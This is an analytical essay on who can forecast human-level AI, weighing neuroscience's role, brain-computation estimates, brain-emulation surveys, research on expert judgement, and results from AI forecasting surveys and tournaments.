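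The last example is doubtful. Engineers developed this kind of attention to improve machine translation, and even *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), an earlier report with the same title, calls the transformer's version "rather abstract" compared with the brain's. The other examples are sound, but in each case engineers borrowed a particular finding, such as Hubel and Wiesel's from around 1960, and had no theory of how the brain produces intelligence. This history gives good reason to expect more useful ideas from neuroscience, but little support to Allen and Greaves's claim that AI must wait for a deep understanding of human cognition.

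Both reports came out of a US National Science Foundation workshop in August 2025, which brought together about seventy people from neuroscience, AI, robotics and related fields. They use the term NeuroAI for research that applies computational principles from the brain to improve AI and uses AI to study the brain. Zador and colleagues identify three gaps in current AI that they think scaling alone is unlikely to close.

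Zador and colleagues' clearest example is physical work. They write that AI "passes the bar exam but cannot clear a dinner table and wash the dishes", and that no existing system can make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen. A robot has to act in real time on noisy, partial information, handle unfamiliar objects and deal with the consequences of its mistakes. Neither FrontierMath nor ARC-AGI-3 tests any of this. Zador and colleagues also cite successes, including robots that learn to walk over natural terrain and drones that race as well as human champions, but these tasks are much narrower than housework.

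They also argue that AI doesn't learn as animals do. A doctor improves with every patient, whereas most AI systems stop learning once training ends. Engineers get around this by giving the model access to documents or a longer context, the stretch of text it can take into account at one time. Zador and colleagues call these measures workarounds, because the model itself doesn't change. Results on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning unfamiliar games, suggest that workarounds can achieve a lot. Astra scored 62.7% under standard conditions and, on the same day, 99.9% in a setup that used OpenAI's own tools for managing its context. Better handling of context therefore probably made much of the difference. The objection still holds for learning that has to last for years, because working out a game's rules this way doesn't change the model's network.

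Finally, AI uses energy much less efficiently than the brain. Zador and colleagues estimate that training a leading language model takes around 50 gigawatt-hours of electricity, while a brain runs on about 20 watts. At that rate, a brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first twenty years, so one training run uses as much energy as about 14,000 brains do in that time. The comparison somewhat overstates AI's disadvantage, since the brain starts with a design that took evolution hundreds of millions of years to produce, and a company can copy a trained model as often as it likes. Inefficiency makes AI expensive but not impossible, and could delay human-level AI if money or electricity ran short. So far, companies have been willing to pay.

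Fellous and colleagues go further and hypothesise that a generally intelligent agent needs a body. They argue that the only agreed examples of intelligence have bodies, and that the complex behaviour of animals such as chimpanzees is evolutionarily continuous with that of humans. This is a weak argument that intelligence requires a body, because all those examples also have a metabolism and share a common ancestor, and nobody concludes that intelligence requires those. Fellous and colleagues also count a simulated system as embodied if it senses and acts on its surroundings.

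More importantly for w, an AI could need a body without its builders needing brain science. A company could put a model in a real or simulated robot and train it by trial and reward without consulting a neuroscientist. If Fellous and colleagues are right, text alone won't be enough for general intelligence, but their argument would raise w only if engineers also needed to know how brains control bodies.

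They also suggest that a body may be key to moving from "simulated" general intelligence, which language models may already show, to "actual" general intelligence. This distinction matters little for forecasting what AI will do. If simulated intelligence can design a better chip or a better AI system, the intelligence explosion doesn't require the actual kind. The embodied Turing test, which *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023) proposes as a guide for research, matters little to the forecast for a similar reason. To pass, an artificial animal has to deal with the physical world as skilfully as its living counterpart. The test is a sensible goal for robotics, but a machine that failed it could still automate AI research.

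NeuroAI researchers have an interest in the answer because they are asking for money, hardware and training programmes, which makes their concessions especially informative. Zador and colleagues accept that scaling current approaches "may well continue to produce gains", and say that their alternatives will be needed whether the current approach levels off "in three years or in fifteen". Fifteen more years of gains could extend past many of the dates that forecasters now dispute. Fellous and colleagues' report lists as one of NeuroAI's weaknesses that most AI researchers "do not care about neuroscience". If that is true, recent progress has depended little on current brain research. For work done at a computer, the evidence favours a w closer to 0.2 than to 0.9. For physical work w should be higher, although the difficulty of building good robots doesn't by itself show that neuroscience would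 solve it.

### The brain as a measure of computing power

Neuroscience can help with a forecast even if AI doesn't need to imitate the brain, because the brain's workings are evidence of how much computing is enough for human-level performance. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, tried to estimate the amount for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He measured it in floating-point operations per second, which are basic arithmetic steps such as additions and multiplications, and considered four methods:

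1. Estimate how many operations a computer would need to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to do the brain's tasks.
2. Take a part of the brain whose job machines can already do approximately, and scale up to the whole.
3. Work out an upper limit from the brain's energy supply and the least energy that physics allows for processing information.
4. Use the rate at which information moves around the brain as a clue to how much it can compute.

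A simplified example shows how the first method works. Koch and Tononi estimate that the brain has about 200 trillion synapses. If each passes on one signal a second, and a computer needs ten operations to reproduce the effect of a signal, the total is 2 × 10^15 operations per second. The figure of ten is a guess that neuroscientists can improve. If they find that a neuron's branches do a lot of calculating of their own, the figure should be higher.

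Carlsmith found estimates of between 10^13 and 10^17 plausible from this method. Overall, he thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough to match the brain's performance, and saw a less than 10% chance that it would take more than 10^21. He consulted more than thirty experts, including the neuroscientists Eve Marder, Anthony Zador and Konrad Kording. But he didn't try to get a representative sample, and he suspected that the people he spoke to leaned towards lower figures. He also wrote that he was not a neuroscientist and that neuroscientists had no consensus on the question.

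In 2020 a chip that cost about $10,000 could do around 10^14 operations per second, and the Fugaku supercomputer about 4 × 10^17. If Carlsmith was right, computers were already fast enough to run a program as capable as the brain, but nobody had such a program. Training a program takes far more computing than running it. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an image-recognition program used about 10^10 operations to classify a picture but had taken about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many.

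His colleague Ajeya Cotra used his estimates in her forecast, the biological anchors model. According to Karnofsky's *AI Timelines*, the model mainly estimates how much it would cost to train an AI model as big as a human brain on the hardest tasks people do, and when that would become affordable. Writing in about 2021, Karnofsky took the forecast to imply a chance of more than 10% of transformative AI (AI that would change society on the scale of the industrial revolution) by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. He reports that neuroscientists reviewed Carlsmith's estimate and machine learning researchers reviewed Cotra's model. This used the two professions better than asking either for a date would have, because each judged the part it knew something about.

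Corrections from neuroscientists could move a forecast like this by many years without overturning it. Suppose that the amount of training a company can afford doubles every year, and that the amount required rises in proportion to the brain's computing power. If Carlsmith's figure were a hundred times too low, the forecast date would be six to seven years later. Moving from the bottom to the top of his plausible range would delay it by about thirteen years.

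Finding that the brain is more complicated than Carlsmith assumed wouldn't necessarily justify even that much delay. He estimates how much computing would be enough, and he notes that the most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's. The bigger uncertainty is whether enough training would produce the right program at all. Someone with a high w would say it wouldn't. Carlsmith left this question open, and we can't answer it by counting synapses.

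### What the parts of a chip reveal

Counting the brain's parts is also far from knowing how they produce intelligence. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, showed how large this gap is by applying neuroscientists' methods to the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers that engineers understand completely. They simulated a version of the chip running the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They treated the games as equivalent to an animal's behaviour and the chip's 3,510 transistors as equivalent to its neurons. Unlike neuroscientists, they had a perfect wiring diagram and could record every transistor at every moment.

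They began by disabling one transistor at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to parts of the brain. About 1,560 of the transistors were necessary for all three games, and about as many made no difference. Another 186 were each necessary for only one game. Each of these helps with some simple operation, such as addition, that one game used and the others didn't, but a researcher who knew nothing about computers might conclude that some were specialized for Donkey Kong.

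Other methods did little better. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the last dot drawn on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. Averaged over a region, the chip's activity had rhythms similar to a brain's, but these were by-products of its calculations. A statistical test of how regions influence one another got some connections right but missed an obvious one. Jonas and Kording did find the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory by looking for patterns across all the transistors at once. Even this didn't reveal how the chip reads an instruction, carries it out and moves on to the next, which introductory computer science courses teach.

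Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, had already imagined a neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and discovers that the video card is necessary for video, but Jonas and Kording carried out the analyses. They warned against generalising too quickly, since brains differ from chips in many ways and their functions may be more cleanly divided by region. They also tested only a small range of behaviour, because the simulation only started up the games. On the other hand, the chip should have been easier to understand than a brain, as it has a single type of transistor and no randomness. They concluded that neuroscientists would fail to understand a microprocessor "given the approaches they are currently taking", and did not claim that they never could.

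The experiment supports Linden's view that more data need not bring more understanding, which is a reason to keep our estimate of the brain route's chances low. It also weakens the case for letting neuroscientists judge forecasts of human-level AI. Someone may know a great deal about neurons, synapses and brain regions without knowing which of their features make a brain intelligent, and so be unable to tell how much of the brain a machine could do without.

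AI builders also struggle to understand their own systems. Jonas and Kording wrote that the more complex artificial neural networks were "still completely opaque" even to the people trying to explain them. Today's far larger models are still largely opaque, yet builders have kept improving them. Builders may not need to understand either the brain or their own networks to make AI systems that work.

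### Copying a particular brain

Engineers could perhaps copy a brain without understanding it. In *The Singularity Doesn't Require Understanding* (2011), a reply to Linden, the technology writer Lincoln Cannon accepted that understanding of the brain grows slowly. But he argued that engineers might need only to scan a brain in enough detail and reproduce the result in a computer, just as a child can ride a bicycle without knowing the physics.

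The simulation of Jonas and Kording's chip ran the games perfectly because its makers had copied the wiring and knew exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs. They would not have needed a theory of how Donkey Kong works. No one has the same knowledge of every kind of neuron and synapse, which is why Allen and Greaves said that even a good scan of a brain would not be enough. Copying a brain requires detailed knowledge of its parts but not an account of how they produce a mind, so it is easier than Linden assumed and harder than Cannon suggested.

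Neuroscientists are well placed to judge how long it would take, and Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, asked them. Between August and October 2024, they surveyed 312 neuroscientists about memory and about whole brain emulation, a digital copy that reproduces a brain's internal causal structure so closely that it responds just as the original would. Of these, 33 had published on how the brain stores memories, and 279 had presented work at a conference on computational neuroscience. Each person gave the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone would have emulated at least one member of three species. The medians were:

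| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The dates are rough because respondents had to choose from a fixed list that jumped from 2095 to 2125. Response rates were low, at 12.1% for the memory specialists and 7.3% for the conference group. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so it can't have attracted people because of their views on emulation. Computational neuroscientists may still be more hopeful about it than the rest of the profession. Kendziorra also belonged to the European Biostasis Foundation, which has an interest in brain preservation.

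Still, this is far better evidence than a science writer's impression of what brain researchers think. Only 10.3% of respondents put the chance of ever emulating a human brain below 10%, so Nicolelis's view that no engineering can reproduce the brain appears to be a minority one. But respondents' dates for emulation are decades later than 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity. If copying a human brain has only a 10% chance by 2075, it can add very little to a forecast of human-level AI by 2045.

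The survey also gives a reason to be careful when one neuroscientist speaks for the others. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked how likely it was that someone could in theory decode memories from a well-preserved brain. The median answer was 41%, but answers clustered around 10% and 75%. Respondents' guesses about their colleagues' answers correlated strongly with their own answers (0.76). Linden believed that the vast majority of brain researchers shared his doubts. He may have been right, or he may have honestly mistaken his own view for theirs, but his word alone was weak evidence.

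The neuroscientists' dates matter much more for mind uploading, which is part of Kurzweil's vision. Every way of copying a person's brain depends on neuroscience, so w is 1, and any doubt neuroscientists have about uploading applies in full to the forecast. The respondents' median estimate was a 40% chance that a preserved brain, combined with general knowledge of how that species' brain cells behave, would contain enough information for an emulation with the original's memories. With recordings from the living brain as well, the median was 62%. These estimates were of what is possible in theory with ideal preservation, not of what anyone will achieve.

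Even a perfect emulation would leave open whether the copy was conscious. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues defined emulation by causal structure and behaviour, without mentioning consciousness, so their respondents could expect one by 2125 without believing that it would feel anything. Neuroscientists who study consciousness, such as Koch and Tononi, have evidence and theories that AI builders and forecasters lack, though they disagree with one another. Their doubts about whether a copy would be conscious bear on Kurzweil's promise that people will live on as software, but not on whether machines can do people's work.

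## Can anyone be an expert on when AI will arrive?

Someone who knew exactly how much AI depends on brain science would still have to estimate how long the work will take. The cases for neuroscientists, AI builders and forecasters all assume that training or practice can make a person good at such estimates. Psychologists have studied which kinds of judgement improve with experience, and their findings offer a way to check this assumption before human-level AI arrives.

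### What makes expertise possible

By around 1990, decision researchers had found that experts often judged badly, while cognitive scientists had found them better than novices at almost everything. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that the two groups had studied different kinds of work. Decision researchers had looked mainly at people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, and cognitive scientists had looked at experts in subjects like physics, where the material doesn't change while the expert studies it. In his theory, competence requires knowledge of the subject, certain psychological traits, the mental skills for hard decisions, good strategies for making them, and a suitable task. The theory predicts that someone who has the first four will still perform poorly if the task is unsuitable.

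Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), tried to settle a similar disagreement of their own. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating errors in people's intuitions, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders and others whose intuitions were remarkably good. They found that they agreed about when to trust a professional's intuition. Two conditions must hold:

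1. The environment is regular enough to contain reliable signs of what will happen next.
2. The person has had long practice at reading those signs, with quick and clear feedback.

An experienced nurse can sense that a newborn has a dangerous infection before the blood test shows it, because there are early signs and she has seen many sick infants. A stock trader has no such signs, since the price already reflects what the public knows. A fire commander can trust his instincts in an ordinary house, but not in a skyscraper whose supports have lost their heat shielding, because he has had no chance to learn how such a building behaves. In all these cases, the person's confidence is a poor guide to whether the intuition is sound, because a baseless intuition can feel as convincing as a skilled one.

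Shanteau found real skill among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and insurance analysts, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Auditors, for example, may be reliable about the money a firm's customers owe it and much less so about signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein think most professions are mixed in this way, and that neither the professionals nor the people watching them can easily tell where the skill ends. People who make the credential argument overlook that someone can be an expert on one question about intelligence and no better than a layman on another.

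The two conditions apply to intuition, but a forecaster can use a formula instead. Simple formulas often beat professionals when the available cues predict the outcome only weakly, because a formula weighs the cues the same way every time. But Kahneman and Klein say that building one requires a set of similar cases, a reliable measure of the outcome, and conditions that are unlikely to change enough to make the formula obsolete. Nobody has a set of similar cases for human-level AI, and people who forecast a singularity expect conditions to change more than ever before. A timeline model can still make its author's assumptions explicit, but many of them have to be chosen by judgement.

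The five questions inside a singularity forecast meet the two conditions to very different degrees:

| Question | Are there regular signs to learn? | Who gets feedback, and on what? |
|---|---|---|
| Can machines match human intelligence at all? | Few, because it can happen for the first time only once | AI builders, on one ability after another; nobody on the whole |
| By what route? | Some, because methods that work tend to keep working for a while | AI builders, on their training methods; neuroscientists, on models of parts of the brain |
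| When? | Good ones for computing power and test scores over a year or two; unknown over decades | Forecasters and AI builders, on questions that close within months; nobody on the final date |
| Will self-improvement compound? | Unknown, because there is no earlier case | AI builders at the leading companies, on how much AI speeds up their present work |
| What happens to society? | Very weak for large political and social changes | Forecasters, on near-term effects |

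No group has practised predicting when AI will arrive, the question that gets the most attention. Even forecasters have practised only on events up to about a year away.

How regular the signs are over a longer period depends on what kind of work remains. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, distinguish "grind", which takes a lot of labour and money, from insight, which takes a new idea. People estimate grind fairly well: video game studios often miss their release dates, but seldom by a ridiculous amount, even though much of the work is creative. Mathematicians, by contrast, rarely try to say when someone will prove a famous conjecture. AI is even harder to predict, because nobody knows which insights it still needs, if any, whereas a mathematician at least knows what the conjecture is.

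Many forecasters have predicted that AI will arrive when computers reach some level of power comparable to the brain's. This assumes that the remaining work will take effort but no new insight, and Armstrong and Sotala objected that forecasters often give no argument for that assumption. Clark's dispute with LeCun is largely about how much insight is still missing, and practice at estimating engineering work doesn't help settle that.

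### Ninety-five predictions

Armstrong and Sotala also examined the dates people had actually given. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, had searched the literature since 1950 and collected 257 predictions about AI. Of these, 95 included a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong went through them and reduced each to a single year:

- If the predictor gave a range, he took the midpoint.
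- If the predictor gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year.
- If the prediction combined several experts' views, he took the median expert's.
- If the predictor mentioned only a weaker or a superhuman kind of AI, he used that date without correcting it, since there were about as many of one kind as of the other.

Some phrases required a judgement call. "Within forty years" counts as twenty years if it describes a range and forty if it describes a deadline. Armstrong read extracts from the sources to decide such cases, and he and Sotala published the data so that others could make their own estimates.

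The resulting dates had almost no pattern. Experts' predictions covered the whole range and were often fifty years apart. Seven predictions, three of them by experts, fell after 2100. Armstrong and Sotala took this spread as strong evidence that experts were not predicting well. If people with the same training reach opposite conclusions, the training can't be what produces the right answer. This argument is the soundest part of the study, and it works without anyone knowing when AI will arrive.

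Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions resembled those of non-experts. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) said that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. They concluded that there was no sign that experts added anything of value to the estimates.

The comparison between experts and non-experts turned out to rest on a mistake. Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the published data did not classify people as experts or non-experts. The column Armstrong and Sotala used seems to have recorded how each predictor justified the date, with "expert authority" as one possible entry. An expert who argued from a model could therefore end up among the non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error, but people still cite the finding. *Artificial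 General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of forecasting methods by the research organisation RAND, quotes it as evidence that nobody can yet show skill at predicting human-level AI.

AI Impacts' comparison by profession did find differences in how soon people expected AI, but these don't show which group is more accurate.

The resemblance to failed predictions is also weaker evidence than it seems. Fifteen cases is a small sample, and a prediction can't have failed until its date has passed, which excludes most long-range predictions. Even a perfect match would prove little, because a prediction of "twenty years" made in 2010 may still be right even though the same prediction made in 1970 was wrong.

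The clustering of predictions doesn't depend on who counts as an expert. Of all 95 predictions, 34 fell in a single ten-year band. The usual explanation is that a date about twenty years away is close enough to make the predictor's work seem important, but too distant for anyone to check during the predictor's career. Armstrong and Sotala called the experts' share in the band weak evidence for this explanation, and the RAND review adds that the data set was small. Armstrong's midpoint rule may also have created part of the cluster, since it turns every range of forty years into a prediction of twenty.

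In the AI Impacts surveys, the date by which respondents gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving was 45 years away in 2016, 38 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and about 17 at the end of 2024. If the habit were strong, that distance would have stayed about the same, so respondents were clearly reacting to something other than the passing of time. But the two latest figures have moved into the range the habit would produce, so the next few surveys will be a better test. If the distance drops well below 15 years, habit can't be the explanation.

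Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. About 18% would have done so if the dates had been spread evenly from thirty years before the expected death to thirty years after it, so the data give almost no support for the law.

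This result only partly answers Zorpette's complaint in IEEE Spectrum that singularity dates fall conveniently within the forecasters' lifetimes. A forty-year-old who expects AI in fifteen years counts against the Maes-Garreau law but still fits Zorpette's description.

### Sixty-nine years between two wordings

The AI Impacts surveys contain stronger evidence about what researchers know, because the survey team randomly assigned respondents different versions of the questions. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would outdo human workers at every task, and others when they would do so at every occupation. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the forecasts gave an even chance of this happening by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also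 found gaps of more than sixty years.

Forecasts also depend on how a survey asks for probabilities. Half the respondents, chosen at random, named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that machines would be able to do every task. The other half gave the chance of this happening within 10, 20 and 50 years. The even-chance date was 17 years away for the first group and 34 years away for the second.

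An astronomer who knows the date of the next total eclipse will give the same answer whether asked when the moon will cover the sun or when the sky will go dark at noon. If answers move by decades with the wording, most respondents probably have no settled estimate and make one up when they see the question, using whatever the wording brings to mind. Kahneman and Klein describe this process with a simpler example. People who are first asked whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000 think of expensive cars, and then give a high estimate of the average. They are confident in that estimate and deny that the first question influenced it.

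There are several replies on the researchers' behalf. Grace and colleagues, who say they don't know what causes the gap, point out that the two questions differed in more than one word:

- Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- People asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to go. Thinking about hard cases may have made them more cautious.
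- Some may have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations, or may have answered when employers would adopt the machines, although the instructions told them not to.

These explanations make the respondents look more sensible without making their dates more useful. If thinking about surgeons adds decades to a forecast, people who answered about tasks had probably not thought about surgeons. If respondents expect science to be disrupted for long enough to explain much of the gap, 2047 is not their real forecast, and newspapers that reported it as one were wrong.

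A better defence is that the 69-year gap exaggerates the disagreement, because the survey's averaged curves rise very slowly in later decades. If the curve rose by one percentage point every five years after 2047, a group whose answers were only 14 points lower would reach 50% seventy years later. The earlier part of the curves supports this defence, since respondents gave a 10% chance by 2027 for tasks and by 2037 for occupations, a gap of only ten years. But the survey took place in 2023, so the wording still lengthened the wait for a 10% chance from four years to fourteen.

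In one passage, the RAND review makes the gap look more reasonable than it is by contrasting the automation of all occupations with machines that can do most professions as well as a typical human. Those would differ in difficulty, but the second definition comes from Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey. The people who answered 2047 were thinking about every task. RAND's researchers disclose that they used language models to draft most of the review and checked the drafts themselves, but they evidently missed this error.

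The forecasts moved earlier even after allowing for the wording effect. Between 2022 and 2023, the even-chance date moved 13 years earlier for tasks and 48 years earlier for occupations. Even the people asked to name chances, which led to later dates, expected a shorter wait in 2023 than the combined group had in 2022. Researchers may therefore be able to tell that AI is coming sooner than they used to think, even if they can't say within decades when it will arrive.

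Respondents also seem unaware of how little they agree. Asked how much they differed from the typical AI researcher about the date, only 10% said "a lot", although individual forecasts varied enormously. Like the neuroscientists who assumed their colleagues shared their views on memory, many AI researchers apparently don't get clear feedback even on what others in their field believe.

### Practice on questions that close within months

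Armstrong and Sotala thought forecasters could do better. They recommended breaking the problem into parts, fitting models to the available data and making interim predictions, and were surprised by how many forecasters did none of these. All three have become much easier since 2012. The RAND review reports that scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level academic questions, rose from about 8% for OpenAI's o1 to 37% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Someone who predicted each new model's score would have learned within months how far off they were. Forecasters can get the same kind of practice from METR's time horizons, which follow a trend regular enough to learn from.

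Forecasters can also learn general lessons this way. In 2020, AI researchers released MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects that was supposed to stay difficult for years. GPT-3 scored about 43%, compared with roughly 90% for human experts. By 2023, GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Many later tests have also become too easy sooner than their designers intended, so a forecaster who has underestimated how quickly AI would improve on several of them has good reason to expect fast progress on the next one. Both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions hold fairly well for questions like these, and people can probably become skilled at answering them.

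Whether that skill carries over to the singularity is much less certain, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. One reason is that forecasters can score almost equally well on short questions while holding very different views of the next decade. Suppose one forecaster thinks AI's time horizon doubles every four months and another thinks it doubles every five. After six months, their predictions differ by a factor of about 1.2, which an ordinary measurement error could hide, but after five years they differ by a factor of eight.

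Practice at short-range forecasting may even do harm. Kahneman and Klein note that financial analysts get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements, while their long-term failures come to light slowly and ambiguously. The analysts gain confidence from their short-term work and carry it over to their long-term judgements. An AI forecaster with an excellent record of predicting test scores could easily become too confident about a date for the singularity in the same way.

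The feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to spot patients about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he gave them the disease. AI forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. According to the RAND review, optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up AI. Companies also train their models to do well on well-known tests, so forecasters may be learning to predict what companies will work on next rather than how soon machines will match people.

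RAND's researchers found no empirical basis for deciding whether to give more weight to AI builders' knowledge of the subject or to superforecasters' skill at forecasting. They cite a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists still disagreed substantially about AI's dangers after months of structured discussion, and take this as a sign that skill at short-term forecasting may not transfer to such questions. The evidence for this is weak, since one side may have been right all along, but it does show that the superforecasters' outstanding record on short-term questions did not persuade the specialists.

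The review rates the available signals by how consistent and independent they are. It gives high ratings to trends in computing power, the amount of investment and the general shift towards earlier dates, and a low rating to specific dates. The high rating for the shift towards earlier dates seems generous, since the review also warns that forecasters' shared social circles can lead them to make the same errors.

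The best argument that short-range forecasting skill matters is that some of the disputed dates are now close. Practice on one-year questions was nearly irrelevant when forecasters expected human-level AI in fifty years. But the AI Futures Project's November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 extends just under 14 months ahead. That is about as long as the longest question in IARPA's forecasting tournament, so it falls within the range where superforecasters have shown skill, although the event is far stranger than anything in the tournament.

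People who give early dates will soon learn whether they were right, while someone who expects human-level AI in 2060 can keep saying so for decades whatever happens. The only way to test a late date sooner is to ask the forecaster what AI still won't be able to do next year.

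## Which group has predicted AI progress best?

Since 2021, several research groups have asked forecasters what AI will be able to do in the next few years and recorded their answers. A comparison between professions is fair only if everyone answers the same questions in the same weeks, with probabilities that nobody can revise later, and the organisers choose a scoring rule before they know the results. Few famous predictions about AI meet these conditions. Usually the predictor picked the question, gave no probability, and had no rival who answered the same question.

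The Brier score, which IARPA's tournament used, is the usual way to score forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, it is twice the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, and lower is better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that in 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave 8.6%. AI did so in July 2025, so the superforecasters' answer scores 2 × 0.977², or 1.91, and the specialists' 2 × 0.914², or 1.67. If AI had failed, the scores would have been 0.001 and 0.015, slightly in the superforecasters' favour.

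The specialists scored better on this question, but that doesn't prove they judged it better. If the real chance in 2022 was below about 5.5%, the superforecasters' estimate was closer to it and they were unlucky. Telling luck from judgement requires a long run of questions.

### The tournament of 2022

The Olympiad question came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the largest head-to-head comparison so far. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, ran it over four months in 2022. According to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. They discussed their forecasts in teams and could win prizes for written arguments that made others' forecasts more accurate. The experts included specialists in nuclear weapons and disease as well as AI, so some of the AI questions had answers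 from only a handful of AI specialists.

The two groups disagreed widely about when AI would arrive. The tournament defined "advanced AI" as a single system with four abilities:

- pass for human through two hours of hostile questioning
- answer questions in many fields
- solve programming problems of the kind set in job interviews
- learn a hard Atari game in 100 hours of play

The median date for such a system was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among nine AI specialists. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed, while the five AI specialists who answered gave 9%. All forecasts were final by 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

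Both groups' long-range answers contained contradictions. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that by 2070 the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year, but only a 3% chance that it would by 2100. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so some of them must have contradicted themselves. The AI specialists' medians were even less consistent, at 15% by 2070 and 5% by 2100.

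The institute has since scored the 38 questions, out of 172, that had known answers. Four of them were about AI's abilities, and both groups had thought the actual results unlikely:

| What happened | Chance superforecasters gave it | Chance AI specialists gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (57 academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
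| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On average, specialists had given these outcomes a 24.6% chance and superforecasters 9.7%. This is the best evidence that AI specialists predict AI better than skilled generalists do.

Over all 38 questions, however, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering in their own fields. The climate questions help explain why. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram by 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and the experts did so by more. In both fields, experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did, so their forecasts were better on AI and worse on climate technology. The AI experts may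 have known something the superforecasters didn't, or they may just have been optimistic about their own field. The four AI results can't show which, because they all came from the same few years of rapid progress in language models.

Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The choice of questions favored these rules somewhat, because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of all the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but no more accurate than extending the trend.

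### A panel that answers every month

In June 2025, the institute started a longer comparison, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which is due to run for three years. It surveys AI scientists, people in the industry, economists and policy researchers, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Most of the superforecasters qualified through IARPA's tournament, and the rest through their accuracy on a public forecasting site. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's white paper, reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, far less time than the tournament's participants had.

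The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's AGI forecasts from April and May 2026. The panel defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and expected it in 2047.

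The expert date is easy to misread because it leaves out the one-in-five chance that panellists won't reach agreement this century. When that is included, the chance of agreement by 2050 is about 40%, and it doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s.

In 2022, superforecasters expected advanced AI 14 years later than AI specialists did, but by 2026 their median date for AGI was three years earlier than the experts'. The two surveys used different definitions and many different people, but the panel has also asked the same people twice how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale with electricity at 8. The superforecasters were more sceptical at first but changed their answers more over nine months, with their average rising from 7.50 to 7.89 while the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

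AI overtook some of the panel's shorter-range forecasts almost immediately. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The hard set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Luck may have helped, but it is a poor explanation for reaching the 2030 forecast five years early.

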